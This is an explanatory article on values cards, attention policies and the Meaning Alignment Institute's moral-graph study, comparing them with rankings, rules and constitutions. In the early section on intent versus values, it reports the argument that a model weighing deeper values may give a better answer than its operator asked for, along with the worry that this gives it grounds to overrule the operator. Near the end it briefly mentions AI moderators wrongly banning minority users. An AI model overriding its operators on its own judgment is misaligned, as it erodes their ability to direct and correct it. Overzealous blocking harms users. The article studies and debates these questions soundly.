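# Values cards and attention policies as a way to record human values for AI

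## Values cards and the problem they were made for

A values card is a short record of one thing that a person cares about. It has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of what the person looks for when making a certain kind of choice, such as how to advise a friend in distress. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, introduced the format in 2023 so that AI developers could train their systems on what people value. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interviews a participant about a difficult choice and drafts a card, which the participant can then correct. Later steps merge the cards of many people and collect judgements about which values are wiser.

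### Serving the user's intent, or serving human values

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue good ends. Much of it has a narrower aim, alignment with intent, which means making a system do what its user or operator wants. There is a fair case for stopping there. An obedient system is less likely to turn against the people who run it, the disaster many in the field fear most, and a developer who aims only at obedience doesn't have to decide whose moral views the system should hold.

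Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that AI models that obey their operators can still do too much harm. Developers train models to refuse users who want to hurt others, but harm from competition is harder to prevent. Suppose that every political party has a model that faithfully helps it win votes. Each party has to keep up with its rivals, so the models grow more persuasive and public debate gets worse, even though every party got what it asked for. Refusals do little to prevent this, because no single request is malicious. Klingefjord and colleagues want models that also weigh what matters to the people in the situation, not only the operator. They also argue that an operator may not know everything that is important in a situation, so a model that recognizes the deeper values at stake may give a better answer than the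 one requested. They regard this approach as a complement to law, which they expect to lag behind the technology.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from models to institutions. A person joins a social network for meaningful connection, but the company counts daily active users, its advertisers count impressions, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. These measures reflect very little of the person's original wish, so a model that served the company perfectly would still not serve that wish. This also weakens the hope in the 2024 paper that changing the models would achieve a lot, since a model with good values would still be working for a company with a revenue target.

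Aligning models with values raises the worries that a machine will have grounds to overrule its operator and that somebody must choose the values. Developers have not settled the matter. In Klingefjord's reading, set out in the February 2026 post *Model Integrity and Character*, OpenAI has committed itself to compliance, with a long list of rules in its published Model Spec, while Anthropic has chosen to describe a character for its model Claude in an 84-page constitution. Klingefjord sides with Anthropic and is an interested party, but the disagreement he describes is real. The institute's answer to the question of who chooses is to collect values from the public, using values cards.

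### What developers train a model on

Developers can't train a model on an aim alone, so they need an alignment target, which is recorded data they can train or judge the model against. Klingefjord and colleagues require that developers be able to turn this data into an objective function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour, and train the model to score higher. They divide aligning a model with human values into three stages: getting values from people, reconciling those values into a target, and training the model on the target. Their paper covers the first two.

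Two kinds of target were already in wide use. One is the set of rankings collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid workers rank several answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict those rankings as a score, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces most of the workers with written principles. The developer writes down how the model should behave, a language model uses those principles to compare answers, and its choices become the training data. In 2023 Anthropic tried a collective version, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles through Pol.is, an online platform for gathering opinions. The institute objects that a ranking comes without a reason and that a principle such as "The AI should be fun" can mean almost anything. In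 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the company's reasons at length, and it calls the document a crucial part of training. The 2024 paper compared its cards with the older, shorter lists of principles.

Klingefjord and colleagues set six requirements for a good target. It should be fine-grained enough to guide a model in a particular situation, and it should generalise to situations that nobody asked about. It should be scalable, meaning that adding participants yields wiser values. Outsiders should find it hard to manipulate. The people whom the model affects should recognise and endorse the values in it, and anyone should be able to inspect it and trace an answer back to the values behind it. These are sensible requirements, but the institute drew them up itself and then designed a target to meet them, so meeting all six is weaker evidence in the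 target's favour than meeting someone else's requirements would be. The test of manipulation also covers only well-meaning people who repeat political slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues leave hackers and other bad actors to later work.

### The parts of a card

The card below, "Epistemic Humility", is an illustration from the 2024 paper, which does not attribute it to a participant. The right-hand column applies each line of the card to an invented case in which a doctor tells a patient about a new drug.

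| Part | Wording on the card | The doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Epistemic Humility | A label for the value |
| Summary | "Qualify my statements to reflect the strength of evidence behind them"; the rest of the sentence adds a willingness to change one's mind | How the doctor tries to speak |
| Attention policy | **DOUBTS** about the claim I'm making due to limits of the methods I used | The doctor notices that the trial was small |
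| Attention policy | **HUMILITY** that emerges when I acknowledge the boundaries of my understanding | The doctor notices when a question belongs to a specialist |
| Attention policy | **CLARITY** that comes from carefully distinguishing facts vs. speculations | The doctor notices which sentences report results and which are guesses |
| Attention policy | **PURPOSE** I feel when I refine my beliefs in light of counter-evidence | The doctor finds it worthwhile to correct last year's advice |

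An attention policy ("attentional policy" in the paper) is a habit of looking for certain things when making a certain kind of choice. In a written policy, the word in capitals names the thing to look for. A policy goes on a card only if it is constitutive, meaning that the person sees attending to that thing as part of living well and not only as a means to some result. In this approach, a value is a set of constitutive attention policies that a person often uses together in one kind of choice.

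Under this definition, many familiar words cover more than one value. The paper includes two more cards that someone might sum up as "honesty". A person who holds "Honest Exchange" watches for ways the listener could misread them and for openings to let the listener speak. A person who holds "Embodied Authenticity" pays attention to bodily sensations that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. Someone could live by one of these values and care little about the others.

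In a July 2024 talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) told his audience that they could ignore a card's title and description, which the software generates, because the attention policies are the important part. This follows from the definition, but it is awkward in practice because readers see the title and description first.

"Epistemic Humility" is written in the first person, whereas cards from the institute's case study, such as "Inspiring Discipline" in the same paper, describe what the chatbot should do. That card's summary is "ChatGPT should inspire and instill discipline." The interviewer asks people how they themselves choose, and the card then becomes an instruction to a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a human therapist, for instance, may not be the best ones for a machine in a therapeutic role.

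### The institute and its funder

Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Oliver Klingefjord, who came from the AI Objectives Institute, announced the Institute for Meaning Alignment in August 2023. Ryan Lowe, the third author of the 2024 paper, did most of his work on it while a researcher at OpenAI. He had earlier worked there on InstructGPT, a language model trained on human rankings, so he had helped to build RLHF before proposing an alternative to it. The institute traces its idea of values to the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang and the economist Amartya Sen.

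OpenAI paid for the first trial. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of 100,000 dollars for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and the institute's project, then named Democratic Fine-Tuning, was one of the ten winners. Edelman presented it at the time as an alternative to both RLHF and Constitutional AI.

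OpenAI funded the study, employed one of its authors and made the model that conducted the interviews, and the interview questions were about OpenAI's own product. These ties do not show that the findings are wrong, but they do make it valuable for people with no stake in the method to repeat the study.

### The case study

The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the procedure once, in 2023, and first described it that October in *OpenAI x DFT*. The 2024 paper analyses the same run, so its figures reflect what GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could do as an interviewer. A current model would probably ask better follow-up questions. It might also write more appealing cards, which people would accept more readily whether or not the cards fitted them.

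The institute recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Cost kept the study to one country. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT, which the authors had chosen to be divisive:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
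- A parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son behave, since he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
- A user asks what weapons the rioters used on January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol.

Matching on three traits does not control for others, such as religion, which is relevant to the first message. Online volunteers may also differ from other people. OpenAI noted that some teams in its grant programme found such participants more optimistic about AI, and more enthusiastic about how AI models behave, than the general public. Participants also picked their own message, so the cards about abortion come from people who chose to discuss it.

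The procedure, which the institute calls Moral Graph Elicitation, runs as follows:

1. The participant tells a GPT-4 chatbot what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the chosen message.
2. The chatbot asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, and may ask for a personal story or a role model.
3. The chatbot checks that the participant cares about these things for their own sake.
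4. GPT-4 writes a values card, and the participant can ask for changes.
5. The software compares the card with earlier ones and merges cards that express the same value.
6. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and judges whether that person became wiser.
7. Where most participants agree, the software records that one value is wiser than the other in a given context, a short description of the situation such as "When advising someone in distress". The cards and these comparisons make up the moral graph.
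8. A developer uses the graph to guide and judge a model. The 2024 paper sketches this step without carrying out any training.

The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The study added a task in which participants looked through other people's cards, some written for a different message, and marked those that would be wise to apply to their own message. They then took a survey. For comparison, the institute also ran two Pol.is consultations with 300 Americans each. One repeated Anthropic's public exercise, and the other asked about the abortion message.

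The output was a graph of 85 values and 100 comparisons, based on few votes per comparison. Five hundred people reading three stories each could give at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 per comparison. The true average is lower because some judgements were about pairs of values that were left out of the graph.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with new participants by October 2026, though the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to extend it. In 2023 the institute hoped for a worldwide run with 100 cases instead of three, and in 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and would soon know whether users preferred it. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset and a paper within four to six months. The final report on that grant gives no results and refers readers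 to the institute's newsletter. The posts listed there up to February 2026 deal with economic institutions, the character of models and full-stack alignment, and none announces a second run. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues used the 2023 run again as their worked example, and in a table of competing approaches they described their own family of methods as "still mostly theoretical".

So a single run has to provide the evidence on two questions. The first is whether the format captures reflection, in which people examine what they care about and then clarify, confirm or change it. A card records what someone attends to on the day of the interview, and OpenAI reported that many of its grant teams found that public views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. If a card only restates that day's opinion in more careful words, it has little advantage over a survey answer.

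The second question is whether a card written by a language model captures what the participant means. People may approve a card because it is accurate, or because it is fluent, flattering and close enough. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a stricter check on a related task. Its participants first talked with a chatbot, which charted their values from the conversations. In a 90-minute interview, they then compared charts from different sources, including some that deliberately reversed their values, before learning which was which. The institute's participants each judged the card the software showed them, without a deliberately wrong version to compare it with.

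## Choosing what to record: preferences, rules or attention

Before interviewing people about their values, designers have to decide what to record. Klingefjord and colleagues compare four options, using the message from the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The table below gives an entry in each format for two people who disagree about her. The ranking adapts an example that Edelman and colleagues use for the same message. The other rows follow the 2024 paper, and the last row paraphrases it.

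| Format | A person on the left | A person on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (a ranking of answers) | Recommending an abortion ranks above recommending that she keep the baby | Recommending that she keep the baby ranks above recommending an abortion |
| Rule | "Pro-choice" | "Follow the word of the religious leader" |
| One-word values | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| Attention policies | Ways to encourage her to choose for herself, with no other agenda; actions open to her that affirm her autonomy | People in her life whose experience could give her perspective; chances to see her life as someone older would |

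Only the attention policies came from participants. Klingefjord and colleagues made up the other entries in their table as examples. Their table has "Leftist abortion policies" where the one above has a ranking, but that is a political position, and no developer would use it as training data.

A ranking is the easiest of the four to use. A developer can train a model on thousands of rankings, and the model learns to give similar answers to similar messages. But suppose the girl adds that her parents will throw her out if they hear she is pregnant. Neither of the ranked answers dealt with that, and the ranking contains no reason the model could apply to the new situation.

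"Pro-choice" is a position on what the law should allow. A model could conclude from it that someone considering an abortion should make the decision herself, but not how to talk to her while she is undecided. "Follow the word of the religious leader" is a clearer instruction, but it fails if her pastor and her parents' priest disagree. "Freedom" is compatible both with giving her a list of clinics and with asking whether her boyfriend is pressing her to end the pregnancy.

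With the attention policies, a model can draft an answer and then check whether it mentions an older person she might trust and whether it leaves the decision with her. These checks still make sense after she brings up her parents. A model could also satisfy both columns by helping her think of an aunt or a pastor to talk to and leaving the choice to her. The main attraction of the format is that two people with exactly opposite rankings could accept the same answer.

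Part of that agreement comes from what the format leaves out. The person on the right may believe abortion is wrong, but the right-hand attention policies don't record this. Edelman and colleagues report that people who began with a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came, on reflection, to focus on things like trusted mentors and the girl's own faith and conscience. Perhaps these people discovered what lay behind their first answer. But an attention policy describes what to look for, and the card has no place for a verdict, so the interview might have produced much the same lines from someone whose view of abortion had not changed. Someone who thinks abortion kills a child does not think talking to a mentor settles the matter.

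The comparison is also unfair to rules, because it sets a slogan against full sentences. "Encourage her to make her own choice, and don't push an agenda" is a rule too, and it has nearly the same content as the first attention policy in the left-hand column. Smaller differences remain. A rule specifies an action, while an attention policy specifies what to look for and leaves the action open. The policies also come from choices that participants described.

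Klingefjord and colleagues set three conditions for the human input used to build an alignment target. People must be able to understand it, it must be clear enough to use in judging a model's behaviour, and there must be some way to combine input from different people. Rankings meet these conditions fairly well, since anyone can say which of two answers is better and RLHF already combines such judgements into a score. Any objection to rankings therefore has to be about what they leave out.

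### What a ranking leaves out

Developers who train on rankings usually assume a model of choice that comes from economics. It treats a person as picking the option they find best, with some random error:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c. U(c) is its utility, a number for how good the person finds it, and E averages that utility over the ways the option might turn out. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they pick at random, and as β grows the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1. If a rater gives answer A a utility of 1 and answer B a utility of 0, the rater picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

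Developers infer U from the picks. One rater may pick A because it respects the girl's freedom, and another because it is shorter, but both produce the same data and therefore the same U. The method must also assume that people try to get what they want. If β and U both change sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so developers can't tell from choices alone whether a person pursues their preferences or systematically works against them.

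In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the use of this picture in alignment research "preferentist" and break it into four claims: people act roughly as if maximising a utility function; rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do so too; aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They argue that none of these claims holds in general.

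Their main objection is that a preference only orders two options. The ordering may reflect a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. They suggest describing decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by several distinct concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness; they weigh these evaluations against each other where they can; and then they decide. Someone might find one answer to the girl more honest and another kinder, and conclude that kindness matters more in this case. A ranking records the decision, while a values card records something about the evaluation, since it lists what the person looks for. Neither records how the person weighed honesty against kindness, which is one reason the institute needs a further step in which people compare values.

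Sometimes people can't weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good. A utility function can't represent that, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

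Some decision theorists consider such gaps irrational, because others could exploit them. Suppose the person swaps freedom with poverty for security without freedom, then pays 1,000 dollars to swap back, having no preference against either trade. They end up where they started but 1,000 dollars poorer. If the argument works, a rational agent must eventually put all its values on one scale, and there would be little point in recording them separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following recent work in decision theory, that the person can protect themselves by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap, because freedom with poverty and a fee is worse than the freedom with poverty they gave up earlier. This is a good defence of keeping values separate, but it does not show that a card is a good way to do so.

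"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align a system with standards that fit its role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Such standards are closer to a professional code than to a values card, which records what one person attends to, so a reader could accept the paper's whole critique of preferences and still choose rules. By its own account, the paper covers a lot of ground briefly and does not try to be decisive on any one thesis.

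Edelman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, also object that data on people's choices doesn't separate the different influences on those choices. A person who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, and a person addicted to a social network looks the same as one who loves it. A company that optimises for choices can therefore cultivate a bad habit and describe the result as giving people what they want.

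They add that preference rankings cause trouble when groups disagree, because rankings leave out people's reasons. One group may put free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth. Another may put moderation first because it protects people's dignity and safety. Each group has reasons the other could consider, but their rankings show only that they differ. Likewise, if a society comes to reject slavery, its rankings show only a change in tastes. This objection matters most when people reflect on their values, since a series of rankings can show that someone changed their mind but not whether they learned anything.

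### How many researchers say what they mean by values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferentist approach dominant, and a later review measured how common it is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) answered thirteen questions about each of 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values, while 9% started from principles. They also found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not identify whose values they were discussing. Only 3% gave what the reviewers call a thick description, one that places a value in the social life of the people who hold it.

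The sampling method favours this result. The reviewers began with four influential papers and collected work that cites them, and three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title. Researchers who study values in other traditions would have had less reason to cite them. The 82% figure therefore describes the RLHF literature better than it describes alignment research as a whole.

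The reviewers also often disagreed. In 75% of cases, two reviewers of the same paper agreed on whether it defines value. Most papers got a "no", so reviewers guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about two-thirds of the time. On thick and thin descriptions they agreed only 53% of the time, so the 3% figure deserves little weight. The broad finding that most papers don't define value probably holds, because reviewers would have had to misread a great many papers to miss definitions if they were common. It is evidence of researchers' habits, but not of whether those habits are bad. On that question, Smart and colleagues start from the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

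### What defenders of preferences can say

Economists and philosophers have long known that addiction and bad information can distort people's choices. Some separate the preferences that show up in behaviour from those that should count towards a person's welfare. Others discard choices made under distorting conditions, or ask what a person would prefer without their biases. People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to define a deep value as something a person wants to want. A compulsive scroller wants to keep scrolling but wishes they didn't want to, and a theory that includes second-order preferences can record both facts.

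Edelman and colleagues reply that every such correction depends on a judgement from outside the theory, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice. This is true, but the card depends on outside judgements too. The interviewer keeps an attention policy only if the participant sees it as part of living well, and what counts as living well is itself a judgement. In both cases the designers can leave the judgement to the person, by asking the scroller whether they endorse the scrolling or asking a participant whether something matters for its own sake.

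Developers can also improve the estimates without leaving the framework. Despite their criticism, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend treating many human mistakes as the result of limited time and attention. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, and try to estimate what they would choose if they were more reflective and better informed. Developers can also replace the single utility number with a separate score for each value, or use representations that leave some pairs of options unranked, so that the data can represent the person deciding whether to emigrate.

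The best argument for preferences may be that a developer can check them against behaviour. A developer who estimates someone's utility function U from half of their choices can test the estimate on the other half. A card records a person's own account of what they attend to, and people may describe how they would like to choose rather than how they do. The case study relied on what participants said about their cards in the survey and did not track their later choices. A failed prediction would not prove a card wrong, since someone can care about patience and still lose their temper. But if a card never predicted its owner's choices better than a stranger's card did, it would be hard to say what it had recorded.

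### Whether models find the value behind a choice

The missing reasons would matter less if models could work out people's values from their choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether they can. They give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that mistakes this coincidence for the patient's reason will recommend another family doctor, when any doctor who explains things well would do.

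The researchers built such coincidences into the benchmark on purpose. In one example, a user choosing software to analyse legal contracts prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and behaves the same way with everyone. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which this pairing holds. It then has to predict a choice in which the pairing is switched, so that the harm-avoiding tool never adapts and the error-correcting one does. The model has followed the deep value if it predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding tool, and the surface feature if it predicts the adaptive one.

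The researchers took eleven values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's theory of basic values, which psychologists use widely. After asking crowdworkers which features were shallow, they paired these values with twenty surface features, such as formal or informal address. The choices covered eight fields, including health care, finance and law.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the deep value in 30% of about 105,000 usable answers, compared with 50% expected by chance. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. Additional examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the rate fell to 25%, apparently because they focused on surface features in their reasoning. When the researchers explicitly told the models to follow the deep value,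 the rate rose only to 33%.

In the examples, the value and the surface feature predict the user's choices equally well, so this isn't simply a failure to understand people. Somebody who always picks the adaptive tool may just like tools that adapt. When the researchers checked the material with human participants, they predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but they knew the user's value from the start, so the result doesn't show how often people would infer the value from the choices. The researchers call their design a worst case and consider differences between models more informative than the raw score. They gave the models examples in a prompt and did not train them on the choices, and their newest model dates from April 2025, well behind the systems of late 2026.

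The researchers also told the models which values the options embodied, and the models then did well on the same checks that the human participants had passed. They had much less trouble recognising a named value than inferring one from choices. This is a good reason to write values down rather than have a model infer them from rankings. It is no reason to prefer attention policies, because the benchmark states its values as short definitions, such as "An Agent should not harm others", the sort of general principle that the institute considers too vague. To show that attention policies do better, someone would have to take a card and a one-sentence principle from the same person and test which better helps a model predict that person's next choice.

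### Principles, and how much the model has to supply

Developers already write values down in constitutions, specifications and prompts. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text", meaning text with no commitment to what a value is or how values fit together. In their example, a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction "be helpful" doesn't determine which it should do. If the model does something harmful, the developer adds another instruction, such as "be safe", and can't foresee how the two will interact.

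They compare this to programming in a language without types. A type declares what kind of data may go in a certain place, so software can catch some errors before the program runs. Free text has no comparable check, so it also lets in material that isn't a value at all. When a participant in a public consultation writes "Family Values", the phrase may express political loyalty or be shorthand for a detailed view about the welfare of children. A reader can't tell which from the words alone, or whether the participant or an AI system came up with them.

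Klingefjord and colleagues considered the best reply to this themselves. A developer could keep the principles vague, ask the model for "wise" or "context appropriate" answers, and rely on what the model has learned about those words from human writing. They write that this "could work", but object that outsiders couldn't find out what the model's values were, and that nobody could make sure it had the best values rather than average or biased ones. These objections about oversight still hold. The worry that a model will misread a vague instruction has probably weakened, since models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

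The principles have improved too, since Anthropic's constitution now gives reasons for them. Reasons achieve much of what Edelman and colleagues want from structure. If the developer writes that a model should help students in ways that leave them able to do the work themselves, because they will need the skill later, the take-home exam is easier to resolve.

Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it has precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties that attach to roles. A constitution that included reasons, rules for which provision takes priority, and a collection of decided cases would have most of these features. Klingefjord and colleagues object to adding cases because somebody must first choose the experts who decide them. This is a fair objection about who supplies the content, but it doesn't show that the content has to take the form of attention policies.

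A values card is also text that a model must interpret. If the policy is to encourage the girl to choose for herself with no other agenda, the model must decide whether mentioning adoption introduces an agenda, and whether leaving it out does. It had to make the same kind of judgment with "be helpful", though over a wider range. Klingefjord and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that attention policies are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid". In their sample dialogue, cards guided the model more closely than principles did, but one of the researchers played the user.

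The comparison with types also overstates how rigorous a values card is. A type checker applies a mechanical test and gets the same result every time. A values card has a fixed layout, but a language model judges whether each line belongs on it. Edelman and colleagues criticize free text because nobody can prove that a system guided by it will never recommend self-harm, but nobody can prove that for a system guided by values cards either.

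### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" to address the faults of both rankings and free text. The name comes from philosophy, where a thick concept both describes and evaluates. "Honest" is thick because it praises a witness and also tells us something definite about her, while "good" is thin because it praises her with little description. A thick model limits what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar limits how people form sentences but not which opinions they express.

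A model can set several kinds of conditions. It may restrict what a value is about or how to write it down, as the institute does with constitutive attention policies. It may require a connection to real life, so that a norm counts only if some community practises or accepts it. It may require that a value stay useful across many people and situations, as honesty does and a passing local taste does not. Or it may test whether one value improves on another, such as by correcting an omission or showing how to balance two conflicting values. Respect for the person one is talking to, for example, might explain when honesty should come before tact. The institute's procedure restricts the format when it writes cards and looks for improvements when participants compare them.

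Several of these conditions could apply to ordinary principles, and one of them arguably favours norms over personal values. A developer who asked communities which norms they live by, and recorded the answers with their reasons, would have a thick model with no attention policies in it. Edelman and colleagues accept this, and their examples of thick models include methods in which an AI system works out which rules the people involved could justify to each other. The argument for thick models is therefore broader than the argument for values cards, and the success of another method would be weak evidence about whether the cards work.

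There is still little evidence for the whole family. Edelman and colleagues say their approach is mostly theoretical, has few implementations and needs several disciplines to work together. In comparing the three approaches, they blame rankings for endless scrolling on social media and text for AI moderators that ban members of minorities who reclaim slurs. They credit thick models with future benefits, such as AI representatives that negotiate limits on infrastructure on behalf of citizens. Comparing the hoped-for benefits of a plan with the problems of working systems will usually favor the plan. They also say it is an open question whether attention policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse, and the usefulness of values cards depends on the answer.

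### Where each format does better

Rankings suit narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them where people are willing to put everything they care about on a single scale, as they might when comparing two summaries of the same news article. Rankings also suit qualities that people recognise but can't describe. Most people can say which of two jokes is funnier, but few could list what they attended to in deciding, so an interview would mainly collect invented reasons. Cards and rankings can also be used together. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a model by having people or another model rate answers for how well they fit a card, which keeps the usual training method but changes the question raters answer.

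Rules are better where predictability matters more than finding the best answer in each case. A model should refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent, regardless of what the user cherishes, and an outsider can check whether it refused. Rules also suit roles with agreed standards, such as a medical assistant's duty to keep records confidential. They can also record prohibitions. Some participants may sincerely think that a chatbot should never help anyone get an abortion. To learn this, the organizers of a public process have to ask for rules, because an interview about attention will turn the same conviction into advice about mentors.

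One-word values give a model very little guidance, but they are useful for comparing large numbers of people. A survey across many countries needs the same short list for everyone, and researchers have validated Schwartz's values across cultures for such comparisons. Attention policies would be too varied to count unless they were merged first.

Attention policies look most promising for open-ended advice, where the right answer depends on details that emerge during the conversation, and where people who disagree about the verdict may still agree on what a good adviser would notice. The abortion message and the one from the parent whose son won't do his homework both fit this description. The January 6 message fits it less well because the user asks a factual question, which weapons the rioters used. A rule to report accurately what the evidence shows would cover most of what the model needs.

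## Telling a value from a means to an end

A father whose pregnant daughter asks him for advice may pay attention to how frightened she is and to whether the neighbours will find out. Both affect what he tells her, but only the first belongs on a values card, because he cares about her fear for its own sake and about the neighbours only because of what they might do. The format therefore depends on a way to tell these two kinds of concern apart, which Joe Edelman worked out two years before he co-founded the institute.

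In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, a five-page draft, Edelman (2021) wanted to replace revealed preference, the practice of inferring what benefits people from what they choose. He admired its use of choices, which are detailed, cover every part of life, and show what people do when they can't have everything. So he kept the idea of learning about people from their choices, but looked at earlier choices.

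### Choosing what to look for

Edelman gives the example of saying something witty to his colleagues. At that moment he can choose between the joke, a second-best joke and silence. He has those options because he had already decided to look for witty things to say and had been trying out phrases in his head. If he had been looking for ways to encourage a nervous colleague, he would have had other options. He thinks the decision about what to look for reveals more about him than which of the options he picks.

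The argument is persuasive partly because attention is scarce. Edelman would like his words to be kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring, but he can't look for all of these at once. Looking for wit means giving up attention to something else, whereas a person can tell a survey that they value kindness without giving up anything.

People don't always choose what they attend to, which weakens the idea that an attention policy is something a person decided on. A man who grew up with a violent father may scan every face for signs of anger. This habit shapes his options as much as any policy would, but he never chose it and may wish he could stop. Habits of attention reflect a person's history as well as what they care about, so Edelman also needs to ask why the person keeps the habit.

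He compares three cases:

- A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash.
- An employee chooses her words carefully because her boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely.
- Someone decides to be more honest with her friends. She recently told a friend about a struggle she was having, and since then the friendship has felt closer, she has found it easier to think of what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

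All three people can point to benefits. For the driver and the employee, the benefits are the whole reason, and each is making a claim about cause and effect, which Edelman calls an instrumental judgement. The honest friend has asked herself something like whether a friendship without honesty would be a lesser one. She treats the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, at least for her, which Edelman calls a constitutive judgement.

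New evidence affects the two kinds of judgement differently. The employee has to keep track of what she gains and loses, and if a more relaxed boss arrives she has no reason to go on. The honest friend can rely on a few good experiences and will think again only if the whole pattern starts to look wrong. This saves her from weighing up honesty in every conversation, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct. Someone who concludes that suspicion is part of dealing sensibly with strangers will tend to notice the strangers who confirm this.

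### Edelman's checklist

Edelman would first check that the person really has the policy by asking about recent occasions and what options the policy brought to mind. Someone with a policy of being vulnerable should remember several chances to be vulnerable, some taken and some not, and should know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable with his father or when he gives a stranger directions. He would then ask four questions to find out whether the policy is a means to an end or a value.

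| Question | Signs of a means | Signs of a value |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it wise to attend to this here? | A few reasons, all aimed at one result, such as staying alive | Scattered reasons, and a sense of having only begun to discover the benefits |
| If the result came anyway, or couldn't come at all, would she still do it? | She would drop the policy and be glad to attend to something else | She would keep it |
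| Would she hand the task to a clone, or automate it? | Yes, and she would count that as a gain | No, she would keep the task for herself |
| Does she monitor the result while she attends? | Yes, so that she can change course if the policy isn't working | No, her whole attention is on the thing itself |

The driver would happily let the car drive itself, but the honest friend would not send a clone to confide in people for her. The second question hardly makes sense in her case, because it is hard to imagine a close friendship in which you tell your friend nothing. This kind of difficulty is a good sign that the policy is constitutive.

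Edelman says that the signs "almost always coincide", but he reports no interviews to support this, and the appendix reserved for a transcript contains only a to-do note. The answers would also probably lean toward calling something a value, because few people would tell an interviewer that they would stop being honest with their friends if they could get the benefits some other way. It would be better to check what people do when the benefit actually disappears, for instance whether the employee still chooses her words carefully under a new boss.

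Edelman argues that whatever passes the tests counts as a "value" in two everyday senses of the word. People use it for things that feel right and meaningful to do, such as being creative, and for the commitments that keep an institution working, as in "the values of science". A scientist's intellectual humility would pass the tests, but whatever she does only to get tenure or collect citations would not. The tests have an advantage here over data on choices, in which the two look much the same.

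### From tests to definitions

Klingefjord and colleagues first define values broadly, crediting the philosopher Charles Taylor, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". They imagine someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a dear friend. This person looks for a place that is open and that allows intimacy. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". The paper's Definition 4.2, which determines what goes on a card, also requires that the person see attending to the criterion as part of living well.

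In 2021 Edelman classified a policy by the judgement that led the person to adopt it. Definition 4.2 instead classifies it by how the person regards it now, which is an improvement because people's reasons change. Someone may take up cooking to save money and ten years later care about how a meal brings the family together, whatever it costs.

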